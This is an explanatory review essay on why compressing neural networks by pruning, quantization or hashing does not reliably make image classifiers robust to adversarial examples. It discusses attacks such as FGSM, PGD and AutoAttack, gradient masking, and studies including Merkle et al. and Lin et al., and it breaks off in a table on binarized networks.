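# Why compressing a neural network does not make it robust to adversarial examples, and what this says about the source of the weakness

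## Compression, adversarial examples and the hypothesis that links them

An adversarial example is an input altered by a small, deliberately chosen perturbation so that a model misclassifies it. An altered photograph usually looks unchanged to a person, yet a neural network that labelled the original correctly may give it a wrong label with high confidence. Network compression is a separate branch of engineering that makes trained networks smaller or reduces the computation they need, mainly by deleting some of their parameters (pruning), storing them with fewer bits (quantization) or training a small network to imitate a large one (distillation). *Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network Compression using Greedy Adversarial Pruning* (O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu, 2022) gives the usual reasons for compression: faster inference, lower power consumption and smaller size.

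Engineers can remove a large share of the parameters in most trained networks with little loss of accuracy, so these networks have many more parameters than their task needs. One hypothesis is that the surplus parameters cause the weakness to adversarial examples. If so, compression should remove the weakness as a side effect.

Compressing a neural network does not reliably make it robust to adversarial examples. A pruned or quantized network that still classifies ordinary inputs well is usually about as easy to attack as the original, and some reported gains in robustness depend on weak attacks or on something the experimenters added to the compression. The leading explanation is that much of a network's vulnerability comes from its use of patterns in the data that do help to predict the label, so a compressed network that stays accurate still uses those patterns. It is harder to say whether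 this explanation is sufficient, because that depends on the details of how people attack and compress networks.

### Adversarial examples as an optimisation problem

A classifier takes an input $x$ (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is small when the network puts high probability on the correct label $y$. An attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and changes the input so as to raise the same loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

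$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $S$ is the set of changes open to the attacker. The attack succeeds if the network gives its highest score for $x+\delta$ to a wrong class.

$S$ is nearly always the set of changes whose size, in some norm, is at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget, so the images the attacker can produce form a ball around the original. Under the $l_\infty$ norm, size is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may alter every pixel value by up to $\epsilon$. Under the $l_2$ norm, size is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so the attacker may concentrate the change on a few pixels. A common $l_\infty$ budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image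 has 3,072 pixel values, so changing each by the full 8 steps gives a perturbation with an $l_2$ length of about 1.74 on the 0-to-1 scale. Robust accuracy, the accuracy on test inputs under attack, means little unless the norm, the budget and the attack are stated, whereas clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered test inputs, depends on none of them.

### The attacks, from weak to strong

The cheapest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives for every pixel the direction of change that raises the loss. FGSM keeps only the signs and moves each pixel by the full budget:

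$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

If the loss were a linear function of the input, no other perturbation within the $l_\infty$ budget could increase it more. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this single step gave a maxout network (one with piecewise-linear units) an error rate of 89.4% at $\epsilon = 0.25$. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes an $l_2$ version, which divides the gradient by its own length instead of taking signs. The same survey reports an error rate under FGSM of around 63–69% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, for budgets from 2 to 32. The error rate changed little over this sixteenfold range, which suggests that a single step falls well short of the strongest attack possible within the larger budgets.

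Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small step size and $\Pi$ is the projection. Under the $l_\infty$ norm, if a pixel has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, the projection moves it back to the edge of the permitted range. Attackers usually start at a random point inside the ball and repeat the attack from several such points. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. In their tests, a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attack classified 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

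Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner turned the problem round. Their attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that the network misclassifies } x + \delta$$

That constraint is hard for an optimiser to handle, so they replace it with a term based on the gap between logits, $\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$, which is positive exactly when the network is wrong. The attack yields a distance for each image, and a study may report the average. These averages are hard to compare with PGD results, because the average distance can rise somewhat while robust accuracy at a given budget stays near zero. The ranking of these attacks by strength is also only approximate. When Mądry and colleagues used PGD to maximise a Carlini–Wagner-type loss, their CIFAR-10 network kept 46.8% accuracy, one percentage point more than under ordinary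 PGD.

All of these attacks can fail because of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attacker although nearby adversarial examples still exist. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show that multiplying all the logits by a large constant can cause this. Every prediction stays the same, but the probability of the predicted class comes so close to 1 that the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic. In one published CIFAR-10 defence they tested, the gradients had vanished in almost every coordinate, which left PGD ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make the attack work far better.

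Their remedy is AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with no settings for the user to choose. Two are versions of PGD that adapt their own step size, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. The others are FAB, which seeks minimal perturbations, and Square Attack, which uses the network's outputs but not its gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and measured a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but two. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. AutoAttack has since become the standard test, and *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the public leaderboard RobustBench used it to assess more than 120 defences. A compression study that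 relied on FGSM alone therefore deserves much less confidence than one that used AutoAttack.

FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner are normally white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the target's weights and gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and applies it to another. Compression makes transfer attacks a practical worry because a company may put a compressed copy of a public network into its product, and an attacker could then compute perturbations on the public version.

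### Pruning, quantization and distillation

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero. If $W$ is a layer's weight matrix and $M$ is a mask, a matrix of the same shape containing only zeros and ones, the pruned layer uses the entry-by-entry product $M \odot W$. The most common rule, magnitude pruning, zeroes weights whose absolute value falls below a threshold, on the reasoning that small weights contribute least to the output. Engineers then often train the remaining weights a little longer to recover lost accuracy. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights, while structured pruning removes whole neurons, filters or layers and leaves a smaller dense network.

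Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest point on a coarse grid with spacing $s$:

$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \text{round}(w / s)$$

Networks commonly store each weight as a 32-bit number. Quantization rounds weights so that they need fewer bits. Eight bits allow 256 possible values and four bits allow 16. Activations, the intermediate values that one layer passes to the next, can be rounded in the same way. Unlike pruning, quantization keeps every connection, so it tests the effect of coarser weights rather than fewer. A less common method, hash compression, randomly groups connections and gives each group a single shared weight. *Security Analysis and Enhancement of Model Compressed Deep Learning Systems* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) uses a version in which the stored weights take up about a fifth of the original memory.

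Distillation trains a student network to match a teacher network's output probabilities instead of only the correct labels. Researchers have used it to shrink networks and, in a variant called defensive distillation, solely to protect them against attack.

### The case for compression as a defence

*Pruned but Not Protected*, an essay on compressed vision transformers (image classifiers that use the attention mechanism also used in language models), rejects the intuition that compression makes a model more robust. According to this intuition, a compressed model has less capacity and computes simpler functions, so it should leave less room for the oversensitive structure that attackers exploit. The essay calls this "understandable and wrong", but the intuition deserves closer examination because it combines arguments that could be true or false independently.

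One explanation is that the weakness comes from surplus parameters. Training constrains a network's behaviour only on inputs that resemble the training data. Parameters beyond those the task needs can take any values that do no harm on such inputs, and these arbitrary values may affect the output when an input moves slightly away from the data. Early explanations of adversarial examples were similar. Goodfellow and colleagues recount that the first guesses attributed them to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with too little regularisation (the techniques that discourage a model from fitting accidents of its training set). *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes a related view, in which adversarial examples lie in improbable pockets scattered through the input space. If surplus parameters were the cause,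 pruning them would raise robust accuracy until it began to remove parameters that the task needs and clean accuracy started to fall.

Two earlier findings counted against this hypothesis. Work cited in the 2021 paper showed that adversarial examples fill dense regions of input space rather than occurring as isolated points. Goodfellow and colleagues found that dropout, pretraining and model averaging, all standard ways of restraining an over-flexible model, did not significantly reduce vulnerability.

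Very simple functions can be extremely fragile, which weakens the separate argument that compression helps through simplicity. The idea is that a smaller network can represent fewer functions, and these might vary more gently, so that the prediction does not flip over a tiny distance. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, which passes a single weighted sum of the pixels through a smooth threshold, to tell threes from sevens. It has no hidden layers and is about as simple as an image classifier can be, yet it misclassified 99% of FGSM images at $\epsilon = 0.25$, compared with 1.6% of clean images. Robustness requires a function that stays nearly constant around each training point and still differs between points of different classes. Goodfellow and colleagues also point out that shallow linear models cannot do this, whereas deep networks can, at least in principle.

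The most precise argument comes out of the same linear model. Take a unit that computes $w^\top x$, a sum over $n$ inputs. If the attacker adds a perturbation $\eta$, the output changes by $w^\top \eta$, and the worst choice under an $l_\infty$ budget is $\eta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$. Every term then pushes in the same direction, and the output grows by

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon m n$$

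where $m$ is the average magnitude of a weight. No pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, but the total grows with the number of inputs, so in high dimensions many imperceptible changes add up to a large one. Pruning cuts the number of terms, and a shorter sum should give the attacker less to work with.

That argument is sound, but the size of the effect depends on which weights are removed. Suppose that a unit has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, that its weights average 0.05 in magnitude, and that $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The attacker can add 3.92 to the output. If pruning deletes the smaller half of the weights, which average 0.02, the remaining half average 0.08 and the attacker can still add 3.14. Removing half the weights reduces the sensitivity by only a fifth, because magnitude pruning deletes the terms that helped the attacker least. The gain in robustness may be smaller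 still, because retraining may enlarge the remaining weights and the response to the clean input, $w^\top x$, may also shrink. Rounding the weights removes terms from the sum only where a weight rounds to zero.

The linear explanation also may not carry over from one unit to a whole network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how networks behave along the straight line from an image towards its FGSM counterpart. The two images lay in different linear regions, contrary to the linear explanation, and the networks were markedly more nonlinear in the FGSM direction than in random directions. The shorter sum may still matter inside each layer, but we cannot predict from it alone what pruning does to a deep network.

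### "Invisible Shield"

The hypothesis was credible enough to attract public funding. In September 2018 the US National Science Foundation began funding a project titled "Invisible Shield: Can Compression Harden Deep Neural Networks Universally Against Adversarial Attacks?" Its sole investigator was Wujie Wen, then at Florida International University. In his curriculum vitae, Wen (2024) lists this grant as $250,000 over three years, along with $10,000 from the Air Force Research Laboratory in late 2017 for a security analysis of compressed networks. His group already had some support for the idea when the project started, since Liu and colleagues had found, to their surprise, that hash-compressed networks were somewhat harder to attack than the uncompressed original.

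The abstract in Florida International University's *EAGER* record (EAGER is the foundation's label for early exploratory grants) lists three tasks. The first is to develop ways of compressing images and audio that weaken an attack before the input reaches the network. The second is to develop "defensive model compression", together with "novel gradient masking/obfuscating methods" that need no retraining. The third is to attack the resulting defences, in simulation and on live platforms. A poster by Wen (2019), in *EAGER*, explains that practical systems have to compress their data and models anyway, so a defence inside the compression step would add little overhead.

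Only part of this work bears on the hypothesis, because compressing the input, for example with a modified form of JPEG, leaves the network and its surplus parameters unchanged. The main result on compressing the model came from Liu and Wen (2023), in *Model Compression Hardens Deep Neural Networks*. The foundation's public repository lists the paper under the project's second award number. Liu and Wen use hash compression to build a "defensive hash classifier" as a first line of defence. They then add "gradient inhibition", a set of methods that shrink and randomise the gradients an attacker would use. They report that the combination greatly reduces the success rate of many attacks, including adaptive white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it.

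So the project's answer to the question in its title involved more than compression. Suppressing the gradient calls for caution, because Croce and Hein could easily make a fragile model look robust in the same way. Adaptive attacks are the right way to address that concern, and Liu and Wen included them. But even if their defence holds up completely, it combines compression with gradient suppression, so it cannot show that the vulnerability was in the surplus parameters.

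### The opposite expectation

Many researchers expected compression to make networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues gave the most developed reason, which is that robust classification should take more capacity than ordinary classification. For example, a straight line might be enough to separate two groups of points. A robust boundary must also keep the whole $l_\infty$ ball of permitted perturbations around each point, which is a small square in two dimensions, on the correct side. The straight line may cut through several of these squares, and then only a more complicated boundary will work.

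Their experiments agreed. They trained networks on the min-max problem

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

which in practice means training on PGD examples generated against the current model, a procedure called adversarial training. For MNIST they began with a tiny convolutional network (two filters in its first layer, four in the next, then 64 hidden units) and kept doubling its size. Under adversarial training, small networks collapsed and predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training of the same networks could give accurate classifiers. Larger networks coped, and their loss on adversarial examples fell as capacity grew. Size helped to some extent even without adversarial training, at least against one-step attacks and mostly at small budgets. *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack*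 (2022) went on to propose extra capacity as a defence in its own right.

Pruning an ordinarily trained network does not necessarily make it less robust. Networks need the extra capacity when they are trained to be robust. A network trained without adversarial examples probably never learned the complicated boundary, so pruning has little robust structure to destroy. One-step attacks are also weak, so the advantage that larger networks show against them after ordinary training might disappear under PGD.

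The expectation was nonetheless common. *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 conference paper, starts from earlier suggestions that robustness and compactness "might sometimes contradict". *Magical-Decomposition*, which deals with small connected devices, assumes that a simply compressed model is often vulnerable. The essay *Pruned but Not Protected* proposes a mechanism for vision transformers. In its account, some attention heads (parallel units that each relate parts of the image to one another) respond to overall structure and others to local texture, and compression damages the structural heads first because they hold the most parameters. The essay gives no figures for this, and all heads in a standard transformer layer are the same size, so it is unclear what "most parameters" means.

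### Where the vulnerability could lie

Compressing a network changes some of its properties and leaves others alone, so the resulting change in robust accuracy is evidence about the source of the weakness, whether or not compression works as a defence. There are four main candidates for that source.

If the weakness lies in surplus parameters, then careful pruning that preserves clean accuracy should raise robust accuracy under both weak and strong attacks. Networks with different surplus parameters should also fail on different inputs, so an adversarial example for the original network should often fail to fool its pruned copy.

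The weakness could instead lie in features of the data. A predictive feature is any function of the input that correlates with the correct label. Some predictive features are non-robust: an attacker can reverse the correlation within the perturbation budget. A network has to rely on predictive features to be accurate. On this view, a compressed network that stays accurate should remain vulnerable to much the same adversarial examples as before.

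A third possibility is that the weakness comes from the geometry of the weights, meaning how strongly each layer magnifies a small change in its input, and in which directions. The arrangement of the weights would then matter more than their number. Two networks of the same size and clean accuracy could differ greatly in robustness, and the effect of compression would depend on the method. Compression would improve robustness if it happened to reduce the magnification, and worsen it if it concentrated the magnification in a few directions.

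The training objective is another possible source of the weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that standard supervised training does not require the learned function to resist adversarial examples. If that omission is the main cause, compressing a network under the ordinary loss should change its robustness little, while compressing it to the same size under the min-max loss should change its robustness a lot.

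More than one of these explanations may be true. The data and the objective are especially hard to separate, because a loss that rewards only accuracy favours any predictive feature, robust or not, and a different loss changes which features are worth using. Removing unneeded weights should be enough on its own to make a network robust only if surplus parameters are the source of the weakness.

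## Attacks aimed directly at pruned and quantized networks

The most direct test of the surplus-parameter hypothesis is to attack a compressed network using its own weights. Several studies have done this and found gains in robustness, mostly under one-step attacks. Under PGD, a multi-step attack, however, light pruning leaves robust accuracy roughly unchanged, and heavy pruning lowers it well before clean accuracy starts to fall.

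### Hash compression and gradient inhibition

Liu and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST and made hash-compressed versions at rates from 1/8 to 1/64. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.29% for the original to 99.25% at 1/8 and 99.13% at 1/64. They attacked each network with a version of FGSM that computes the gradient through the shared weights, using perturbation budgets from 0.1 to 0.5. They also used the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), which changes only the pixels with the most influence on the output. Both attacks succeeded less often as compression increased, although for FGSM the reduction was never more than about 30%.

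Their explanation starts from the size of the weights. A hashed network has fewer distinct weights, and training compensates by making them larger. The range of the weights roughly doubled at a rate of 1/16 and quadrupled at 1/64. Larger weights produce larger logits, which push the probability of the predicted class towards 1. For a final layer with inputs $x_i$ and weights $w_{ji}$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

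$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j w_{ji}\,(p_j - t_j)$$

where $p_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$, and $t_j$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. When the network is confident and right, every bracket is close to zero. The share of gradient values above $10^{-10}$ fell from about 68% in the original to about 19% at a rate of 1/64.

FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient value, so a value of $10^{-20}$ moves a pixel exactly as far as a value of $10^{-2}$. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that smaller gradients produce weaker perturbations therefore doesn't follow for FGSM. Small gradients weaken the attack only if they round to zero in computer arithmetic, or if rounding errors change their signs. In either case the attack malfunctions without the network becoming more robust, as happened when Croce and Hein scaled up a fragile model's logits. Hashing may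 also have changed the network in some useful way, but these tests can't separate that effect from the attack's malfunction.

The defence that Liu and colleagues built on this finding, gradient inhibition, enlarges the weights on purpose. After training, it replaces each weight in a late layer with

$$w + \tau\,\text{sign}(w)$$

Most of the original weights lay within about ±0.1, so setting $\tau$ to 0.1 at least doubles them. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.5, this cut the attack's average success rate from 87.99% to 4.77%. The rate fell most on the uncompressed network, from 95.81% to 1.24%, so the protection doesn't depend on compression. An attacker who knows $\tau$ can subtract it, run FGSM on the restored weights and use the resulting examples against the defended network. The two versions classify clean images about equally well, so I expect many of these examples to fool both. The 2018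 evaluation of gradient inhibition used only FGSM and its hashed variant, but the later work by Liu and Wen added adaptive attacks.

### Sparsity in linear and nonlinear classifiers

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, made the most developed case for pruning. They began with a linear classifier that predicts the sign of $w^\top x$, and defined two measures of robustness. The first, $r_\infty$, is accuracy under FGSM at budget $\epsilon$. The second, $r_2$, is the average $l_2$ distance an attacker must move an image to change a correct prediction. If the two classes are equally common and the classifier has the same accuracy $t$ on both, then

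$$r_2 = \frac{t}{2}\cdot\frac{w^\top(\mu_{+}-\mu_{-})}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad r_\infty \le \frac{t}{2}\cdot\frac{w^\top(\mu_{+}-\mu_{-})}{\epsilon\,\|w\|_1}$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average correctly classified inputs of each class, $\|w\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the weights and $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of their absolute values.

The two fractions are largest for different weights. Suppose there are two inputs, and the class averages differ by 2 on one and by 1 on the other. With weights (2, 1), the $l_2$ fraction is $5/\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24, and the $l_\infty$ fraction (leaving out $\epsilon$) is 5/3, or about 1.67. Pruning the smaller weight makes both fractions equal to 2, which helps the defender under the $l_\infty$ norm and the attacker under the $l_2$ norm. For linear classifiers, then, sparsity can help against $l_\infty$ attacks but probably not against $l_2$ attacks.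 Even the $l_\infty$ result is only an upper bound on accuracy under attack, so sparse weights allow higher accuracy without guaranteeing it.

For nonlinear networks, Guo and colleagues argued that sparsity should help under both norms. They used the local Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change near a given input. Changing a prediction requires a perturbation at least as large as the gap between the top two logits divided by this constant. They proved that if pruning removes weights at random, an upper bound on the expected constant falls as it removes more weights.

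This theorem supports much less than it appears to. In the proof sketch, the bound falls because random deletion might leave every unit in the last hidden layer inactive, so that the network gives the same output for every input. That is very unlikely at ordinary sizes. If a unit has 300 inputs, half of them inactive, and 90% of its connections are deleted at random, the chance that no active input still reaches it is $0.95^{300}$, about 2 in 10 million, and the argument requires this to happen to the whole layer. Magnitude pruning is also not random, and it can narrow the gap between the logits as well.

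The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Guo and colleagues repeatedly deleted the smallest third of the remaining weights and retrained. In linear classifiers on MNIST, as predicted, accuracy under FGSM tended to rise, while the average $l_2$ distance fell from the first round of pruning onwards. In nonlinear networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, both measures rose with sparsity up to a threshold and then fell. Penalising activations instead of deleting weights produced a similar pattern. In a small fully connected network, increasing the share of inactive units from 45% to 76% raised accuracy under FGSM from 28.6% to 39.9%, but accuracy fell to 21.0% when 95% of units were inactive.

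Extreme pruning made a convolutional network less robust. With 99% of its weights removed, its accuracy under FGSM was 67.9%, compared with 78.9% for the dense version, and the average distance fell from 2.72 to 1.74. A fully connected network with 98% of its weights removed did better than its dense version under FGSM (38.2% against 26.6%) but worse on average distance (1.11 against 1.39), so whether pruning appeared to help depended on the attack.

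Guo and colleagues measured $l_2$ distances with Carlini–Wagner and with DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the network as linear and steps towards the nearest decision boundary. Carlini–Wagner is a strong attack, so the $l_2$ gains at moderate sparsity are some evidence of robustness. But the $l_\infty$ gains were measured only with FGSM and a version of it with a random first step.

### Removing filters and layers

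Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, removed whole filters and layers and concluded that pruned networks do not inherit the vulnerability of the originals. Their figures don't support so strong a claim. On CIFAR-10, under FGSM with a budget of 8/255, removing 10% of the filters from a 56-layer ResNet raised accuracy from 21.60% to 25.28%. The pruned network still misclassified about three in four attacked images, under one of the weakest attacks. Removing layers raised accuracy by 3.20 percentage points, and removing both filters and layers raised it by 0.36. MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, gained between 0.64 and 1.44 points, while VGG16, an older design, lost 2.21.

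Training explains some of this variation. Jordao and Pedrini trained the CIFAR-10 networks on clean images for another 200 epochs (passes through the data) after pruning them. They also trained the pruned ResNet architecture from random weights. It gained 3.64 points when trained for as many epochs as the original, almost exactly the gain from pruning, but only 1.64 when trained for twice as many. Doubling the number of epochs alone changed the result by two points, more than half the effect they attribute to pruning.

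Jordao and Pedrini also removed filters one at a time, without retraining. For about 80% of the filters, accuracy under FGSM rose while clean accuracy fell by at most one point. They see this as evidence in favour of pruning. But a single filter holds a tiny share of a network's parameters, so the result suggests that FGSM scores shift with almost any small disturbance to the network, and it provides little evidence about surplus capacity.

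### What happens under PGD

Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023) reviewed this literature in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*. They noted that Guo and Jordao, whose pruning studies had favourable results, both retrained their networks after pruning, and that neither reported results for PGD. Most networks in the reviewed experiments were more robust with retraining than without it, so comparing an original network with a pruned, retrained copy mixes the effect of having fewer weights with the effect of more training.

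The review also describes an early study by Wang and colleagues (2018) that did use PGD. Their pruned networks matched the originals on clean images but did worse under FGSM, and neither the pruned nor the original networks withstood PGD. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, the study went unpublished because its experimental evidence was not solid enough, so it is weak evidence on its own. It does illustrate why a difference of a few points under FGSM has little practical meaning when a strong attack brings both networks' accuracy close to zero.

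Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021), in *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, avoided that problem by choosing small budgets. Their weakest attack barely affected the original network and their strongest fooled it on more than half of the test images, so pruning could measurably raise or lower its robustness. They tested four architectures, nine pruning methods and compression up to 64-fold. The attacks were 40-step PGD, Carlini–Wagner and the Brendel–Bethge attack, which limits how many pixels change rather than how much they change.

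The table gives their results for an 18-layer ResNet on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They pruned the smallest weights across the whole network. Each attack column shows accuracy at the largest budget they used.

| Compression | Clean | PGD ($l_\infty$, 1/255) | Carlini–Wagner ($l_2$) | Brendel–Bethge ($l_0$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.57% | 34.77% | 21.64% | 27.66% |
| 2-fold | 86.21% | 37.73% | 24.30% | 31.02% |
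| 4-fold | 86.58% | 34.69% | 18.75% | 26.44% |
| 8-fold | 86.82% | 25.78% | 14.69% | 18.28% |
| 16-fold | 86.01% | 15.78% | 9.22% | 10.23% |

These figures are the clearest evidence here against the surplus-parameter hypothesis, which predicts that robust accuracy will rise until pruning starts to reduce clean accuracy. Clean accuracy peaked at 8-fold compression, where accuracy under PGD had already dropped by nine points. At 16-fold compression, the network still classified clean images slightly better than the original did, but its accuracy under PGD was less than half the original's. The pruned parameters were unnecessary for ordinary classification but evidently contributed to robustness.

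Merkle and colleagues interpret their results more favourably, describing 2-fold and 4-fold compression as "sweet spots" and suggesting that mild pruning removes blind spots, regions of input space that the training data barely cover. Their table shows gains of about three points at 2-fold compression. But the ResNet results come from 256 test images, and an accuracy near 35% on that many images has a sampling error of about the same size. Averaging over five training runs on the same images removes only part of this uncertainty. They also trained each network to convergence again each time they halved the number of weights, so the lightly pruned network had more training than the original.

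Merkle and colleagues also report a result that is harder to dismiss than their others. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, some form of filter pruning gave higher robust accuracy than the original network even at high compression. Magnitude pruning worked better at moderate rates and random pruning at high ones. They call this intriguing but do not explain it. They used gradient-based attacks because they assumed that pruning does not cause gradient masking. That assumption is reasonable when pruning only deletes weights, but retraining can enlarge the remaining weights, as it did in the hashed networks, so the result needs a check with an attack that uses no gradients.

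### How rounding magnifies a perturbation

Lin, Gan and Han (2019) found in *Defensive Quantization* that rounding the activations inside a network made it more vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations. On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet had 94.8% clean accuracy and 39.3% accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 8/255. With 5-bit activations, clean accuracy was almost the same at 94.7%, but accuracy under attack fell to 30.2%. With 4 bits, the figures were 93.9% and 19.0%. Rounding the input image, by contrast, often removes small perturbations, and reducing the number of colours is a known defence.

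Rounding can erase a small change in an activation or enlarge it. Lin and colleagues used activations that range from 0 to 6. Three bits allow eight levels, about 0.86 apart, and one rounding boundary is near 1.29. If an attack moves an activation from 0.90 to 0.95, both values round to 0.86 and the change disappears. If it moves an activation from 1.25 to 1.32, the first value rounds to 0.86 and the second to 1.71, so rounding turns a change of 0.07 into one of 0.86, about twelve times as large.

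Rounding thus makes errors fewer and larger. If activations were spread evenly, a change $d$ smaller than the spacing $s$ would cross a boundary with probability $d/s$, and would then become a change of size $s$. The average change would stay at $d$, but the average squared change would rise from $d^2$ to $ds$. In practice many activations are at or near zero, some way from the first boundary, which may be why rounding does remove very small perturbations. Lin and colleagues compared the activations for clean and attacked images after the first layer of the Wide ResNet. Rounding to 3 bits reduced the relative difference between them when the attack budget was small and increased it when the budget exceeded about 3/255.

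Depth makes this worse because each layer of an ordinarily trained network tends to magnify the difference between the clean and the attacked input. Even a tiny change to the image can become large enough to cross rounding boundaries in later layers, and the next layer magnifies the enlarged error again. In a quantized VGG-16, the difference grew from layer to layer, and grew faster with fewer bits.

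Defensive quantization tries to stop this growth. During training, Lin and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_l \|W_l^\top W_l - I\|^2$$

where $W_l$ is the weight matrix of layer $l$, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $W_l^\top W_l$ equals $I$, the layer preserves the length of any change in its input instead of magnifying it. With the strongest penalty, the 5-bit network reached 51.8% under attack, well above the 39.3% of the ordinary full-precision network. Nearly all of that gain came from the penalty, because a full-precision network trained with the same penalty reached 49.1%. Rounding added only 2.7 points. The result fits the view that vulnerability depends on how strongly layers magnify changes, and gives little support to the idea that fewer bits help by themselves.

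Other studies of plain quantization had different results. Pavlitska and colleagues cite one by Wijayanto and colleagues (2019) in which quantization could improve robustness, and one by Gorsline and colleagues in which it made no difference once the attack exceeded a critical strength. The second result would make sense if strong attacks defeat both the original and the quantized network. The loss of robustness that Lin and colleagues measured for ordinary quantization might also shrink under stronger attacks, since an undefended CIFAR-10 network usually keeps almost no accuracy under PGD at a budget of 8/255.

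### How rounding hides the gradient

Rounding can also make a fragile network look robust, because it disables the calculation that most attacks rely on. For example, a network might take one pixel $x$, compute one activation $a = 2x$ and round it to $q = \text{round}(a)$. It predicts the correct class when $q$ is 0 and a wrong class when $q$ is 1. If the pixel value is 0.24, $a$ is 0.48, so $q$ is 0 and the prediction is correct.

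By the chain rule, the gradient that FGSM needs is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial q}\cdot\frac{\partial q}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

A rounding function is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so the middle term is zero for almost every input, and so is the whole product. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original image and the experimenter records a failed attack. Yet there is an adversarial example only 0.02 away. Raising the pixel value to 0.26 makes $a$ equal to 0.52, so $q$ jumps to 1 and the prediction is wrong.

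Three checks expose this kind of failure:

- Substitute gradients. The attacker keeps the rounding when computing the network's output but treats its derivative as 1 when computing the gradient. In the example, the gradient becomes positive, and FGSM with a budget of 0.02 moves the pixel to 0.26. This trick is known as the straight-through estimator, and engineers also need it to train quantized networks.
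- Transfer attacks from a smooth model, such as the original network or a separately trained copy. A white-box attacker could always use the same perturbations, so if the transfer attack works better than the white-box attack, the white-box attack is faulty.
- Gradient-free attacks. The attacker tries changes to the image and keeps those that lower the score of the correct class. Flat steps do not disable such an attack (Square Attack is one) as they disable FGSM, although they can slow the search.

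### Binarized networks

The most extreme form of quantization stores each weight and activation as −1 or +1. In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) tested such networks, keeping only the first layer at full precision. They used the straight-through estimator, so the flat steps of the binarizing function did not block their attacks, but the results still show a second kind of gradient masking.

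The table covers MNIST networks with 256 filters in the first layer, attacked using FGSM with a perturbation budget of 0.3. For the transfer attack, Galloway and colleagues trained a small substitute network to imitate the target and computed the perturbations on the substitute.

| Network | Clean error | Accuracy, white-box attack | Accuracy, transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 1.06% | 17% | 73% |
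| Binary | 2.3% | 78% | 39% |
| Binary with scaling | 1.2% | 16% | 54% |

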